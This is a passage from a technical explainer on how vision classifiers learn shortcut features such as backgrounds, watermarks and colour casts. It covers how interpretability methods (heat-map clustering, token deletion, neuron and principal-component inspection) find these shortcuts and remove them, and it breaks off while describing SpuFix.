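# Finding and removing shortcut features in vision models using interpretability

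## What a shortcut is and how its harm is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. The labels give the right answer for each picture, but not the property of the picture that makes it right. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) points out that most photographs labelled "butterfly" in ImageNet, a large public image collection, also show flowers, so a network can score well on them by responding to flowers. A *shortcut feature* is a property that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. Other authors call it a "spurious feature" or "confounder".

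A shortcut causes errors when its correlation with the class changes. Kirichenko and colleagues cite networks that detected pneumonia by relying on metal tokens in the chest X-rays, which differed from hospital to hospital. Such a network can score highly on data from the hospitals that supplied its training images but fail at another hospital. Researchers call it a "Clever Hans" model, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' involuntary body language.

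Interpretability is the study of how a trained network computes its answer from an image. Researchers use its methods to find shortcuts, and some then repair the network by editing or switching off the internal features that carry them. An alternative approach skips this inspection and retrains the final part of the network on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the correct answer. Comparing the two approaches requires a shared test case and an agreed metric.

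### The Waterbirds dataset

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a sparrow over a lake "waterbird". The bird's shape is the *core feature*, the property that defines the class, and the water is the *shortcut feature*. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four *groups*, each containing all the images that share one class and one value of the shortcut. A *group label* identifies the group an image belongs to. Ordinary datasets come with only class labels, so adding group labels usually takes extra work.

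Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset around this case. They used the pixel-level outlines in the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection to cut each bird out of its photograph, then pasted the birds onto scenes from the Places image collection. The water scenes were oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes were bamboo and broadleaf forests. They labeled seabirds (such as gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards) as waterbirds, and every other species as a landbird. They put 95% of each class on its matching background in the training set, but split each class evenly between land and water in the validation and test sets.

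Their text gives the total, 4,795 training images, and the size of the smallest group, 56 waterbirds on land. The supplement to *ExMap* (2024), a paper on finding groups with heat maps, has the full breakdown, which agrees with both figures. (Kirichenko and colleagues print the same four numbers but attach them to the wrong groups.)

| Group | Training images | Test images | Accuracy of a classifier that reads only the background |
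|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | 100% |

*Just Train Twice* (2021) and much of the later literature call landbirds on water and waterbirds on land the *minority groups*. The other two groups are the majority groups.

### Scoring a classifier by group

The last column of the table describes an imaginary classifier that ignores the bird and labels an image "waterbird" whenever it detects water. On the training set it gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images right, or 95.0%. It gets every image in the other two groups wrong, but this barely lowers ordinary accuracy, which weights each group by its size, because those groups contain only 240 images.

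Two other measures correct for this. Write $A_g$ for the share of images in group $g$ that the classifier gets right, and $m$ for the number of groups. Then

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g A_g, \qquad \text{average group accuracy} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{g=1}^{m} A_g .$$

The background reader scores 0% on the first and 50% on the second. Average group accuracy is less sensitive to a single weak group, since three groups at 100% and one at 60% still average 90%. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, nevertheless use it as their main measure because, they argue, it assumes nothing about which groups matter more. Sagawa and colleagues use "average accuracy" for a different measure, which weights the four test accuracies by the groups' shares of the skewed training set and so behaves like ordinary accuracy.

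Real networks fall somewhere between the background reader and a competent birdwatcher. *Standard training*, also called empirical risk minimisation or ERM, picks the network parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average error $\ell$ over all $n$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that sum. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, this way. It reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test set and 60.0% accuracy in its worst group.

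Experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues support the claim that the background causes these errors. They trained the same kind of network on their own versions of Waterbirds, then tested it on ordinary test images and on the same birds against plain grey. When bird and background matched in the usual 95% of training images, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the ordinary images and 93.7% on grey. When they matched in every training image, it was 38.4% on the ordinary images and 94% on grey. Removing the background recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, although a bird on plain grey is itself an unusual image for the network.

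The baseline varies between experiments. Standard training gives a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% in one experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, 63.7% in another with more tuning, 73.8% in Kirichenko and colleagues' work, and 76.8% in *ExMap*. A repair that reaches 85% has therefore gained anywhere from about 8 to 25 points, so a gain means little unless the same paper measured accuracy both before and after the repair. Sampling noise also matters, because the worst group is usually small even in the test set. Sagawa and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.9 points for the 63.7% result, and 3.7 points on CelebA, the face dataset described below, whose smallest test group holds 180 images. I would not read much into a two-point difference between methods on either dataset.

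### Why ordinary validation data hide the problem

Developers normally choose between models using a validation set, a random part of their data that they set aside. A shortcut that works on the full data also works on this set. If Sagawa and colleagues had drawn their validation images at random, the background reader would have scored about 95% on them too, and a developer looking for the highest average accuracy would have had no reason to reject it. They deliberately balanced the validation set to compare training methods under stable settings, and they warn that a skewed set would make tuning noisier.

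Delzer and Bender used a harder setup for most of their datasets, with 800 training images, 200 validation images and an equally strong shortcut in both sets. When 98% of each class carries its usual shortcut value, each minority group has eight training images and two validation images, so its validation accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. They found model selection unreliable under these conditions, which are probably closer to a hospital's situation than the balanced Waterbirds split is.

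Computing worst-group accuracy also requires group labels, and nobody can write those for a shortcut they have not thought of. The metric therefore measures the harm from known shortcuts, and reflects an unknown one only if it happens to overlap with groups somebody has already defined.

### Why networks take the easy cue

Networks trained on Waterbirds rely on the background even though it predicts the label less reliably than the bird's shape does. In the training set, the shape always matches the label, while the background matches it only 95% of the time.

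Part of the explanation is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of networks under standard training to rely on the cue that is easiest to fit when several cues predict the label. Delzer and Bender list background textures, colour casts and watermarks as common examples of such cues. The clearest demonstrations use artificial pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues used the Dominoes datasets from earlier work, in which each picture stacks two images. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which even a linear classifier can tell apart, and the bottom half shows something harder, such as a car or a truck. When both halves predicted the training label perfectly, the network relied on the digit and scored 0% in its worst group on test pictures that included mismatched halves. When the digit matched the label in only 99% or 95% of the training pictures, the networks learned the harder half well too, so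 a few counterexamples can shift the bias.

On Waterbirds there are 240 counterexamples and the worst group still suffers. Memorisation is the likely reason. After one pass through the training data, the network of Sagawa and colleagues was right on 86.2% of the training images overall and on 7.1% in its worst group. After 300 passes a network trained with default settings got 100% in every training group, but on new images the worst group stood at 60.0%. It looks as though the network picks up the background early and then deals with the exceptions one by one, which does little for a waterbird on land that it has never met. (The background is probably not solely to blame for the 7.1%. Waterbirds make up 23% of the training images, and a half-trained network that favours the commoner class would miss many of them anyway.)

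### Where a shortcut sits inside the network

A network processes an image in layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones. The numbers that a layer produces for a given image are its *activations*, and together they form a vector $a$, that is, a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The *last layer*, also called the head, is a plain linear classifier on top. For two classes it computes a single score

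$$s = w \cdot a + b,$$

with fixed weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and the answer is "waterbird" if $s$ is positive.

Many interpretability methods assume that the activations have a simple structure, in which each property of the image corresponds to a *feature direction*, a direction in activation space along which that property varies. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, for example, approximate the activations of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, as a constant plus a sum of directions, each multiplied by the amount of that feature in the image. Suppose one direction $v_{\text{bird}}$ stands for the kind of bird and another, $v_{\text{bg}}$, for the background, present in amounts $f_{\text{bird}}$ and $f_{\text{bg}}$. The score then splits into separate contributions:

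$$s \approx f_{\text{bird}}\,(w \cdot v_{\text{bird}}) + f_{\text{bg}}\,(w \cdot v_{\text{bg}}) + \text{the rest}.$$

For example, if the sparrow contributes −2 and the lake +3, with nothing else contributing, the sum is +1 and the answer is "waterbird". Real networks seem to behave almost this way on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues report that the class scores for a picture are well approximated by the sum of the scores for its background alone and its bird alone.

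A repair could change either of two terms in the formula: $f_{\text{bg}}$, the amount of background in the activations, or $w$, so that the last layer gives the background less weight. Changing $f_{\text{bg}}$ requires knowing the direction $v_{\text{bg}}$ or something close to it, while changing $w$ requires only suitable data to refit it on. Both repairs leave the earlier layers unchanged. Retraining those layers too, so that the network stops responding to the background, takes more compute.

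### Other test cases

Papers still use Waterbirds, including *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), despite doubts about whether it is hard enough for modern pretrained networks. Waterbirds is also artificial, and papers often use several other datasets alongside it.

CelebA is a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities, with 40 yes-or-no attributes for each face. In the usual task, the class is hair colour, blond or not, and the shortcut is gender. The training set has 71,629 women and 66,874 men who are not blond, 22,880 blond women and only 1,387 blond men. Being a woman is a fairly weak predictor of hair colour, but only 2% of the men are blond. With standard training, Sagawa and colleagues got 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% in the worst group. Joseph and colleagues instead predict gender and treat blond hair as the feature to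 suppress. Delzer and Bender caution that some of the attribute labels are wrong or inconsistent, and that gender is a complicated visual property, harder for a network to exploit than a colour or a logo.

The ISIC archive holds close-up photographs of skin lesions, and the task is to classify each lesion as malignant or benign. Some photographs show brightly coloured patches stuck to the skin beside the lesion. These patches appear almost only with benign lesions, so a network can learn that a patch means no cancer. The danger is that it may then classify a malignant lesion as benign when there is a patch beside it.

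Camelyon17 consists of microscope images of tissue, either healthy or containing breast cancer metastases, from several hospitals. Delzer and Bender use images from two of the hospitals. Those from one have a pink cast and those from the other are more purple, and Delzer and Bender select them so that colour correlates with diagnosis. They argue that this correlation could easily arise in practice if one hospital mostly did preventive screening and the other mostly treated patients who already had a diagnosis. They also use a small collection of 1,507 ovarian follicle images, in which the shortcut occurs naturally. The task is to judge a follicle's stage of growth from its cell layers, but most follicles can be classified correctly by size alone.

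Added watermarks give the experimenter the most control. Delzer and Bender put one in the lower right corner of every CelebA face, made it bolder on most of the smiling faces and fainter on most of the others, and trained a network to recognise smiles. They know the watermark's exact position and strength, so they can check whether a method finds it and whether a repair removes its influence. The design is modelled on an accidental case, in which an earlier classifier had learned to rely on a copyright tag on horse photographs.

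## Finding shortcuts by grouping heat maps

Before developers can repair a network, they need to know which shortcut it relies on. One long-standing method starts with *heat maps*, which show how much each part of an image contributed to a prediction.

### Making a heat map

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from a class score and works backwards, dividing the score among the neurons of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the general rule. Suppose neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$, and neuron $i$ in the layer below contributed $z_{ij}$ to its activation (typically the activation of $i$ times the weight of the connection). Then $i$ receives

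$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j .$$

If $j$ has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The fractions for each $j$ add up to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and the relevances of the pixels $p$ add up to the class score $f(x)$:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x).$$

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) compares this conservation property to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, under which the current into a junction equals the current out of it. In the earlier example, where a sparrow contributed −2 to the "waterbird" score and a lake +3, an ideal LRP map would assign the sparrow's pixels a total of −2 and the lake's pixels a total of +3. In practice, the rule's denominator can come close to zero when positive and negative contributions cancel, so researchers use variants that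 add a small constant or favour positive contributions.

Grad-CAM, another common method, weights the outputs of a late layer by how strongly the class score responds to them, then adds them up. This gives a coarse map of the important regions, but it does not divide the score among the pixels.

### Why reading maps one at a time is not enough

A heat map explains one prediction. A classifier might recognise most horses by their shape and a fifth of them by a watermark, and somebody who looks at a handful of maps could easily miss the watermark. Delzer and Bender point out that no set of individual heat maps can show that a model consistently avoids shortcuts. Looking at every map is slow, and people tend to look for the object they expect to see, which Anders and colleagues call "investigator bias". They note that testing a whole model for sensitivity to a chosen property has a similar weakness,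 because the investigator has to think of the property first.

### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Lapuschkin and colleagues designed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to sort the heat maps before anyone looks at them. It takes a trained classifier and a set of images, usually all from one class, and groups the images that the classifier seems to handle in the same way. It doesn't need group labels.

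1. Compute a heat map for every image with LRP.
2. Shrink the maps to a common size. Lapuschkin and colleagues added up the relevance in each cell of a 20 × 20 grid, and found qualitatively the same results with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50.
3. Build a similarity graph. Set $w_{ij} = 1$ if map $i$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of map $j$ or the other way round, and $w_{ij} = 0$ otherwise. For $n$ maps they used $k = \log n$.
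4. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, $L = D - W$, where $W$ holds the links $w_{ij}$ and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the number of links of each map.
5. Cluster the maps by their entries in the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, using an ordinary method such as k-means, and inspect the images and maps in each cluster.

The Laplacian is useful because of an identity. If every map $i$ gets a number $x_i$, then

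$$x^\top L x = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(x_i - x_j)^2 ,$$

which is zero only when linked maps have equal numbers. If the maps form three groups with no links between them, there are three independent ways to do this, one per group, and so $L$ has exactly three zero eigenvalues. Real groups usually have a few links between them. Their eigenvalues are then close to zero, and a jump to the next eigenvalue, the *eigengap*, indicates how many groups there are. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised form of $L$ so that they could compare classes of different sizes.

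A person still has to decide whether a cluster reflects a shortcut or a legitimate way to recognise the object.

### The copyright tag and the padded border

Lapuschkin and colleagues tried SpRAy on the test portion of PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. They compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older model that summarises local edge patterns within fixed areas of the image and feeds the summaries to a linear classifier. The two performed almost equally well on horses. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks horse pictures above others, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector model.

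In the LRP maps, the network's relevance fell on the horse and rider, while much of the Fisher vector model's relevance fell on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. The Fisher vector model no longer recognised a horse after the researchers edited the tag out of the picture, and its answer for a sports car changed to "horse" when they pasted the tag in. The benchmark had been widely used for years, apparently without anyone noticing the tag.

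People had found the tag by inspecting heat maps by hand, before SpRAy existed. SpRAy recovered it automatically. It sorted the Fisher vector maps for horses into four clusters:

- a horse with its rider
- the tag in portrait-format pictures
- the tag in landscape-format pictures
- hurdles and other riding equipment

The tag probably produced two clusters because resizing pictures of different shapes to one square grid moves it to different cells. If so, SpRAy groups maps largely by position, and a watermark that appeared in a different place in each picture might not form a cluster. The raw photographs and the network's heat maps each gave a single large cluster, so the separate clusters came from the Fisher vector model, not from the pictures alone.

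The aeroplane class is better evidence for SpRAy, because there it revealed a shortcut that manual inspection of heat maps for all 20 classes had missed. In one cluster of the neural network's heat maps, the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges of the image. The researchers had padded their photographs to a square by repeating the border pixels, which gave many aeroplane pictures bands of plain blue sky. To test whether the network was using these bands, they tried other ways of making the pictures square. Every alternative lowered the average "aeroplane" score on aeroplane pictures, with random noise lowering it most and sky-blue padding much less. On pictures without aeroplanes, padding with a suitable plain colour raised the score. Most of the relevance for this class still falls on the aeroplanes themselves, so the network does not depend mainly on the border. But the border was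 a shortcut that the researchers had introduced in their own preprocessing, and average precision did not reveal it.

Even with automatic sorting, the original procedure takes considerable manual work on a dataset like ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Anders and colleagues therefore extended SpRAy to search datasets with hundreds of classes and millions of images, and used it as the first stage of a method that also removes the shortcut.

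### Grouping activations in a vision transformer

Many newer classifiers are *vision transformers*. The standard version, ViT-B/16, cuts an image into 196 square patches and turns each into a vector called a *token*. Unlike a conventional image network, a transformer accepts any number of tokens, so a researcher can delete part of an image without replacing it with something else.

*Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers* (Kuhn, Sadiya et al., 2025) keeps SpRAy's idea of grouping images but drops the heat maps. The method takes a fine-tuned transformer and a validation set with class labels but no group labels. It averages each image's token activations in the last layer, compresses them to 50 dimensions and splits the images into two clusters. It then takes the 20 most central images from each cluster and picks out the patches whose "keys", the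 vectors that attention uses to match tokens, are farthest from those in the other cluster. A vision-language model captions these patches, and a language model condenses the captions into a short description such as "Chinese writing or characters on the boxes".

A person can read the descriptions and choose the cluster that contains a shortcut. For their experiments Kuhn and colleagues used an automatic rule instead, which picks the cluster $c$ with the highest value of

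$$h_c + e^{-b_{dc}} + \left(1 - e^{-b_{nc}}\right).$$

Here $h_c$ is high when the cluster consists mostly of one class, $b_{dc}$ is the squared error of the predicted probabilities on that class, and $b_{nc}$ is the same error on the other images in the cluster. The rule is meant to find a cluster where the model is confidently right about the main class and confidently wrong about the rest. It always picks one of the two clusters, even when the model has no shortcut, so its choice alone is not evidence of a shortcut.

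Once the method has a cluster, it searches new images for patches that resemble the suspicious ones and deletes them. It then refits the last layer on the images with those patches removed. There were three test sets:

- **ISIC:** skin lesions, with coloured patches beside half of the benign ones.
- **Knee X-rays:** images with an added hospital tag on 50% of the healthy knees and 2.5% of the arthritic ones.
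- **ImageNet-W:** pictures of cartons, many of which carry a watermark in Chinese characters, against a similar-looking class without watermarks.

The method deleted at least one patch in 89.6%, 100% and 86.0% of the images with the shortcut, and in 5.0%, 0% and 8.5% of those without it. Worst-group accuracies, averaged over three runs, were as follows.

| Method | ISIC | Knee X-rays | ImageNet-W |
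|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned transformer | 51.7% | 37.3% | 69.0% |
| Suspicious patches deleted | 61.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Patches deleted and last layer refitted | 74.7% | 81.7% | 87.0% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 59.3% | 41.7% | 80.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 66.3% | 40.0% | 72.0% |

Average group accuracy rose too, from 86.2% to 88.7% on ISIC, from 76.5% to 81.0% on the knee dataset and from 91.2% to 95.3% on ImageNet-W. The whole procedure took about two minutes or less per dataset on a laptop.

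The knee result is the most convincing, because deleting the patches more than doubled worst-group accuracy without any retraining. The comparison with Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which refits the last layer on group-balanced data, is harder to interpret. The ISIC training set held only ten malignant lesions with a coloured patch, and the validation set, a tenth of the size with similar proportions, would have held about one. Balancing groups of that size leaves DFR almost no data to learn from. The comparison therefore supports patch deletion when counterexamples are extremely rare, but does not show that it would beat DFR when they are available.

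Kuhn and colleagues also showed the language models' descriptions, without pictures, to 50 people and asked which one most likely described a shortcut. The participants chose correctly 91.2% of the time, compared with 51.3% expected by chance. The researchers had already checked that the right answer was among the options, so participants had to recognise a shortcut in a list, which is easier than finding one.

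The method was less useful on the older benchmarks. The fine-tuned transformer already exceeded 90% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. On CelebA, the method identified neckties, jewellery and the colour of clothes instead of gender, the intended shortcut.

### Removing one token at a time

Clustering activations shows what a network represents, which may include things that it does not use for its answer. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, measure use directly. They were wary of existing heat maps, partly because earlier work had found that some methods draw plausible maps even for networks with random weights. Their method takes a transformer, an image, its correct label and a bounding box around the object. It records the model's confidence $\hat y$ in the correct class, deletes token $k$, and records the new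 confidence $\hat y_{-k}$. The influence of the token is

$$\Delta_k = \hat y - \hat y_{-k}.$$

Repeating this for all 196 tokens gives a heat map. Deleting a token instead of covering part of the image in grey also avoids the risk that the model reacts to the grey square itself.

Two scores then compare the tokens outside the box with those inside it. The average score (A-TSI) divides the mean influence outside by the mean influence inside, and the maximum score (M-TSI) does the same with the most influential token in each group. A score above 1 means the model relies more on the surroundings than on the object. Lapuschkin and colleagues had used nearly the same average ratio with LRP, but counted only pixels with positive relevance.

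Kang and colleagues applied the scores to the ImageNet validation set, after removing 11,221 images whose boxes filled almost the whole picture. They compared three transformers with the same architecture. One was trained on labels, and the other two, DINO and MAE, were first trained without them. On the 26,317 images that all three classified correctly, mean M-TSI was 0.64 for the model trained on labels, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. The training method evidently affects how much a model relies on the surroundings.

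On the 12,458 images that at least one model got wrong, the means rose to 0.94, 0.83 and 0.84. The results only partly support Kang and colleagues' conclusion that errors are associated with heavier reliance on the surroundings. A-TSI was lower on the misclassified images for two of the three models (0.51 versus 0.54 for the model trained on labels, 0.49 versus 0.61 for MAE). For those two models, M-TSI was also lower on the misclassified images when the object covered more than 80 tokens. The increase was clearest for small objects.

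Small objects also account for many of the highest scores. The three worst classes among correctly classified images were the same for every model: space bar, puck and ping-pong ball. A ping-pong ball may occupy a single token, so the model relies on the players and the table instead. Pictures labelled "space bar" look nearly identical to those labelled "typewriter keyboard", but the box covers only one key. Some high scores came from watermarks, which are shortcuts in the ordinary sense. Kang and colleagues also tested mammograms and found images where the influential tokens lay outside the breast, for example on chest fat, but they do not report how common these were. They acknowledge that nobody has yet checked the scores against images with known shortcuts, so a high score is best treated as a reason to look at an image.

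### Shortcuts that have no place of their own

The tags, watermarks and skin patches in these experiments all occupy a region separate from the object. Heat maps work well for these shortcuts because they assign importance to locations. They are much less informative when the shortcut is a property of the object's own pixels. If a digit's colour predicts its class, the relevant pixels are the digit's strokes, and a heat map for a network that uses colour can look like one for a network that uses shape. Using a bounding box makes this worse, because both of Kang and colleagues' scores count everything inside the box as legitimate evidence.

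Grouping can sometimes help even here. Delzer and Bender coloured half of the handwritten zeros in a dataset red, left every other digit white, and ran SpRAy on the zeros. The heat maps formed two distinct clusters, one for decisions based on colour and one for decisions based on shape. The two strategies evidently produce different patterns on the same strokes, but a person has to look at the original images to see that colour separates the clusters. Without the white zeros for contrast, there might have been only one cluster, with nothing to mark it as suspicious.

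Shortcuts that cover the whole image, such as the pink or purple cast of the Camelyon17 tissue images, are harder still. LRP distributes the score over the pixels, and every pixel carries both the tint and some tissue, so a network that uses only the tint could still produce a map that spreads relevance across the tissue. Deleting one token changes little because the other 195 have the same cast, and deleting every patch that contains the shortcut would delete the image. Blur causes the same difficulty. Examining the network's internal features one by one is a more direct way to investigate which property of the pixels it uses.

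## Finding shortcuts by inspecting individual features

To find out which property of the pixels a network responds to, researchers split its activations into parts and work out what each part detects. Most versions of this procedure have four steps:

1. Split the activations into *units*, such as single neurons or directions in activation space.
2. For each class, measure how much each unit adds to the class score, and keep the units that add most.
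3. Collect the images that activate each of these units most strongly.
4. Judge whether those images have the object in common or something else.

The second step is easy for neurons just before the last layer, because that layer only computes a weighted sum of their activations. If there are $D$ such neurons, with activations $a_1, \dots, a_D$, neuron $j$ adds $w_{kj}a_j$ to the score $s_k$ of class $k$, where $w_{kj}$ is its weight for that class. For example, a neuron with activation 2 and weight 1.5 adds 3 to the score. If it responds to water and the class is "otter", it is a candidate shortcut.

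The choice of units largely determines which shortcuts a method can find and how it goes wrong.

### Neurons of a robust network

*Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used single neurons from a ResNet-50 that had undergone *adversarial training*, in which the training images include small alterations designed to fool the network. Such "robust" networks are easier to inspect because altering an image to increase a neuron's activation produces an exaggerated version of the pattern that the neuron detects. In an ordinary network, this usually produces meaningless noise.

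Singla and Feizi devised a procedure for identifying spurious neurons with the help of crowd workers. For each ImageNet class, it selects the five neurons with the largest average contribution to the class score. Workers see the five images of the class that most activate each neuron, along with a heat map and a version of each image that exaggerates the feature. They decide whether the neuron responds to the main object, a separate object or the background, and the neuron counts as spurious for that class if a majority chooses either of the last two. Singla and Feizi covered 232 classes. A later study covered all 1,000, and workers judged 630 of the 5,000 class-neuron pairs spurious, in 357 classes.

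The judgment applies to a neuron paired with a class, because the same neuron can be a core feature for one class and a shortcut for another. For example, one neuron that responds to flowers is a core feature for "daisy" but a shortcut for "monarch butterfly". Of the spurious features, 63.8% are core features for some other class.

Moayeri and colleagues estimate that judging each class takes 30 to 40 seconds with a good interface. Covering the 768 new classes still took considerable work, with 137 workers completing about 140 tasks each.

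A neuron can cause a false alarm if it responds to different things in different images, because its top five pictures may then be misleading. A second group of workers checked for this by comparing heat maps from a wider sample, the 20% of images in each class with the highest activations. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) reports that 96.5% of the core pairs passed, but only 86.8% of the spurious ones. For the other 83 of the 630 supposed shortcuts, the check did not confirm that the neuron tracks a single cue.

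A neuron may also detect a real cue that other networks hardly use. This is a particular concern here because adversarially trained networks seem to rely on shortcuts more than most networks do.

### Ranking images by their shortcuts

To find out whether other networks use the same cues, Moayeri and colleagues ranked the images within each class by *spuriosity*, the strength of the shortcuts in the image. If $S(c)$ is the set of spurious neurons for class $c$, and $r_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on image $x$, then

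$$\text{spuriosity}(x, c) = \frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{i\in S(c)} \frac{r_i(x)-\mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}} ,$$

where $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are the mean and standard deviation of that neuron's activation over the class. An image with two spurious neurons, one at two standard deviations above its mean and the other at one, scores 1.5. Otters in water come out at the top of their class and otters on land at the bottom. The ranking thus recovers something like the minority groups of Waterbirds without group labels.

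The *spurious gap* is the accuracy on the ten highest-ranked validation images of each class minus the accuracy on the ten lowest. All 89 models tested had a positive average gap, of about 10 to 30 points. The variance of the gaps was 3.1 times as large between classes as between models, and the class-by-class gaps of pairs of models had an average correlation of 0.69. Both results support the idea that the training data determine most of the shortcuts, which would justify searching for them in one convenient network and applying the findings to others.

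The gap doesn't directly prove that a model uses the cue, because photographs without the usual background may be harder for other reasons, such as an unusual pose. In 15.7% of the classes, the gap was negative. Accuracy on "car wheel", for example, was 54.2 points lower for the images with the strongest shortcut, the body of a car. A large, visible car makes the model less likely to predict "car wheel" because ImageNet also has classes for cars. Many of these images contain several objects, and in some the label arguably belongs to a less prominent one.

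The same neurons can also help find shortcuts in new tasks. Moayeri and colleagues kept the robust network fixed, trained only a new last layer on Waterbirds, and found neurons that focused entirely on the background. The waterbird images with the lowest activations showed birds on land. In a hair-colour task on CelebA, they found neurons that focused on the face, and skin colour differed between the images with the highest and lowest activations. They concluded that a model might associate brown skin with brown hair. Earlier work on the dataset had concentrated on gender.

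To reduce the gap, they tuned only the last layer of five models on the 100 training images ranked lowest in spuriosity from each of the 357 classes, stopping once the gap fell below 5%. The gap shrank by 10 to 20 points, and validation accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Tuning on 100 random images per class did not close the gap. Tuning on misclassified images, as in *Just Train Twice* and similar methods, narrowed it only slightly and substantially reduced overall accuracy, perhaps because many errors come from bad labels.

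The random control shows that the choice of images matters. But the researchers used the same neurons to choose the training images and to measure the gap, and they stopped training when that gap was small. The result is therefore weaker evidence about shortcuts that the annotated neurons miss.

### Principal components for each class

Selecting neurons by their average contribution favours cues that appear in most images of a class, because a cue that appears in a minority of them may contribute little to the average. For example, a bird feeder is visible in about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird photographs, but the top five neurons for the class did not reveal it.

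Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for units that explain how images of the same class differ. For class $k$ they multiplied each activation by its weight, which gives a vector of contributions $c(x) = (w_{k1}a_1, \dots, w_{kD}a_D)$. They subtracted the class average $\bar c$ and applied principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$, in order of how much the images vary along them. The contribution of component $l$ to the class score is

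$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_j u_{lj}\Big)\; u_l\cdot\big(c(x)-\bar c\big).$$

The second factor measures how far the image lies along the direction, and the first converts that distance into score. Suppose there are two neurons, whose contributions for some image exceed the class average by 3 and 4, and a component with direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. The image lies $0.6\times3 + 0.8\times4 = 5$ units along it, the entries of the direction add up to 1.4, and $\alpha$ is $1.4 \times 5 = 7$, the same as $3+4$. Since the directions together span the whole space, the contributions always add up to the score:

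$$s_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l(x) + \text{a constant for the class}.$$

A ResNet-50 has 2,048 components for each class, which is too many to inspect, so Neuhaus and colleagues kept the 128 with the most variance. For each one, they altered a plain grey image to maximise $\alpha_l$, again using a robust network so that the result would be recognisable. They then kept the ten components whose images the network assigned to the class with the most confidence. This favours cues that could make the network predict the class when the object is absent.

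A machine learning researcher went through these ten components for every class, and marked a component as spurious if it met three conditions:

- the generated picture mainly showed something other than the object
- the five training images with the highest $\alpha_l$ consistently contained that thing
- Grad-CAM heat maps for the component lay mostly off the object

This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and produced 337 spurious components. A second person checked them all and removed 15, leaving 322 in 233 classes.

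That is fewer than the 630 pairs from the neuron method, but the two counts use different standards. Neuhaus and colleagues looked only for *harmful* shortcuts, which they define as cues that make the network predict a class when the object is absent. A neuron that responds to water and slightly raises the "otter" score would count only if water alone could make the network predict "otter". When they applied their method to the robust network from the neuron study, the bird feeder appeared among the components they examined, even though they looked at only five per class.

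### Spurious ImageNet and SpuFix

To test the definition, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for photographs that contain the cue but not the object. They searched OpenImages, a collection of 9 million pictures, for images with high values of $\alpha_l$. They selected 100 of their shortcuts and, for each one, collected 75 images that two people agreed contained the cue but not the object. At least two of four reference classifiers also had to predict the object's class for each image. The resulting test set, *Spurious ImageNet*, includes bird feeders without hummingbirds, graffiti without freight cars, and flags without flagpoles.

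Each model's score was the area under the curve (AUC), which here measures how often the model gives the class a higher probability for a random photograph of the real object than for a random photograph of the cue alone. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The robust ResNet-50 averaged 0.630 over the 100 classes. Ordinary networks did better, but the cues clearly affected every network trained only on the standard ImageNet data. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger version with about 21,000 classes, helped, probably because it has separate classes for flags and bird feeders.

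The test includes only images that two classifiers had both misclassified, so these scores do not estimate how often such errors occur in practice. They do confirm that the cues alone can cause these errors, even in networks that were not used to find the cues.

*SpuFix*, the accompanying repair, removes whatever the spurious components $S_k$ add to the class score:

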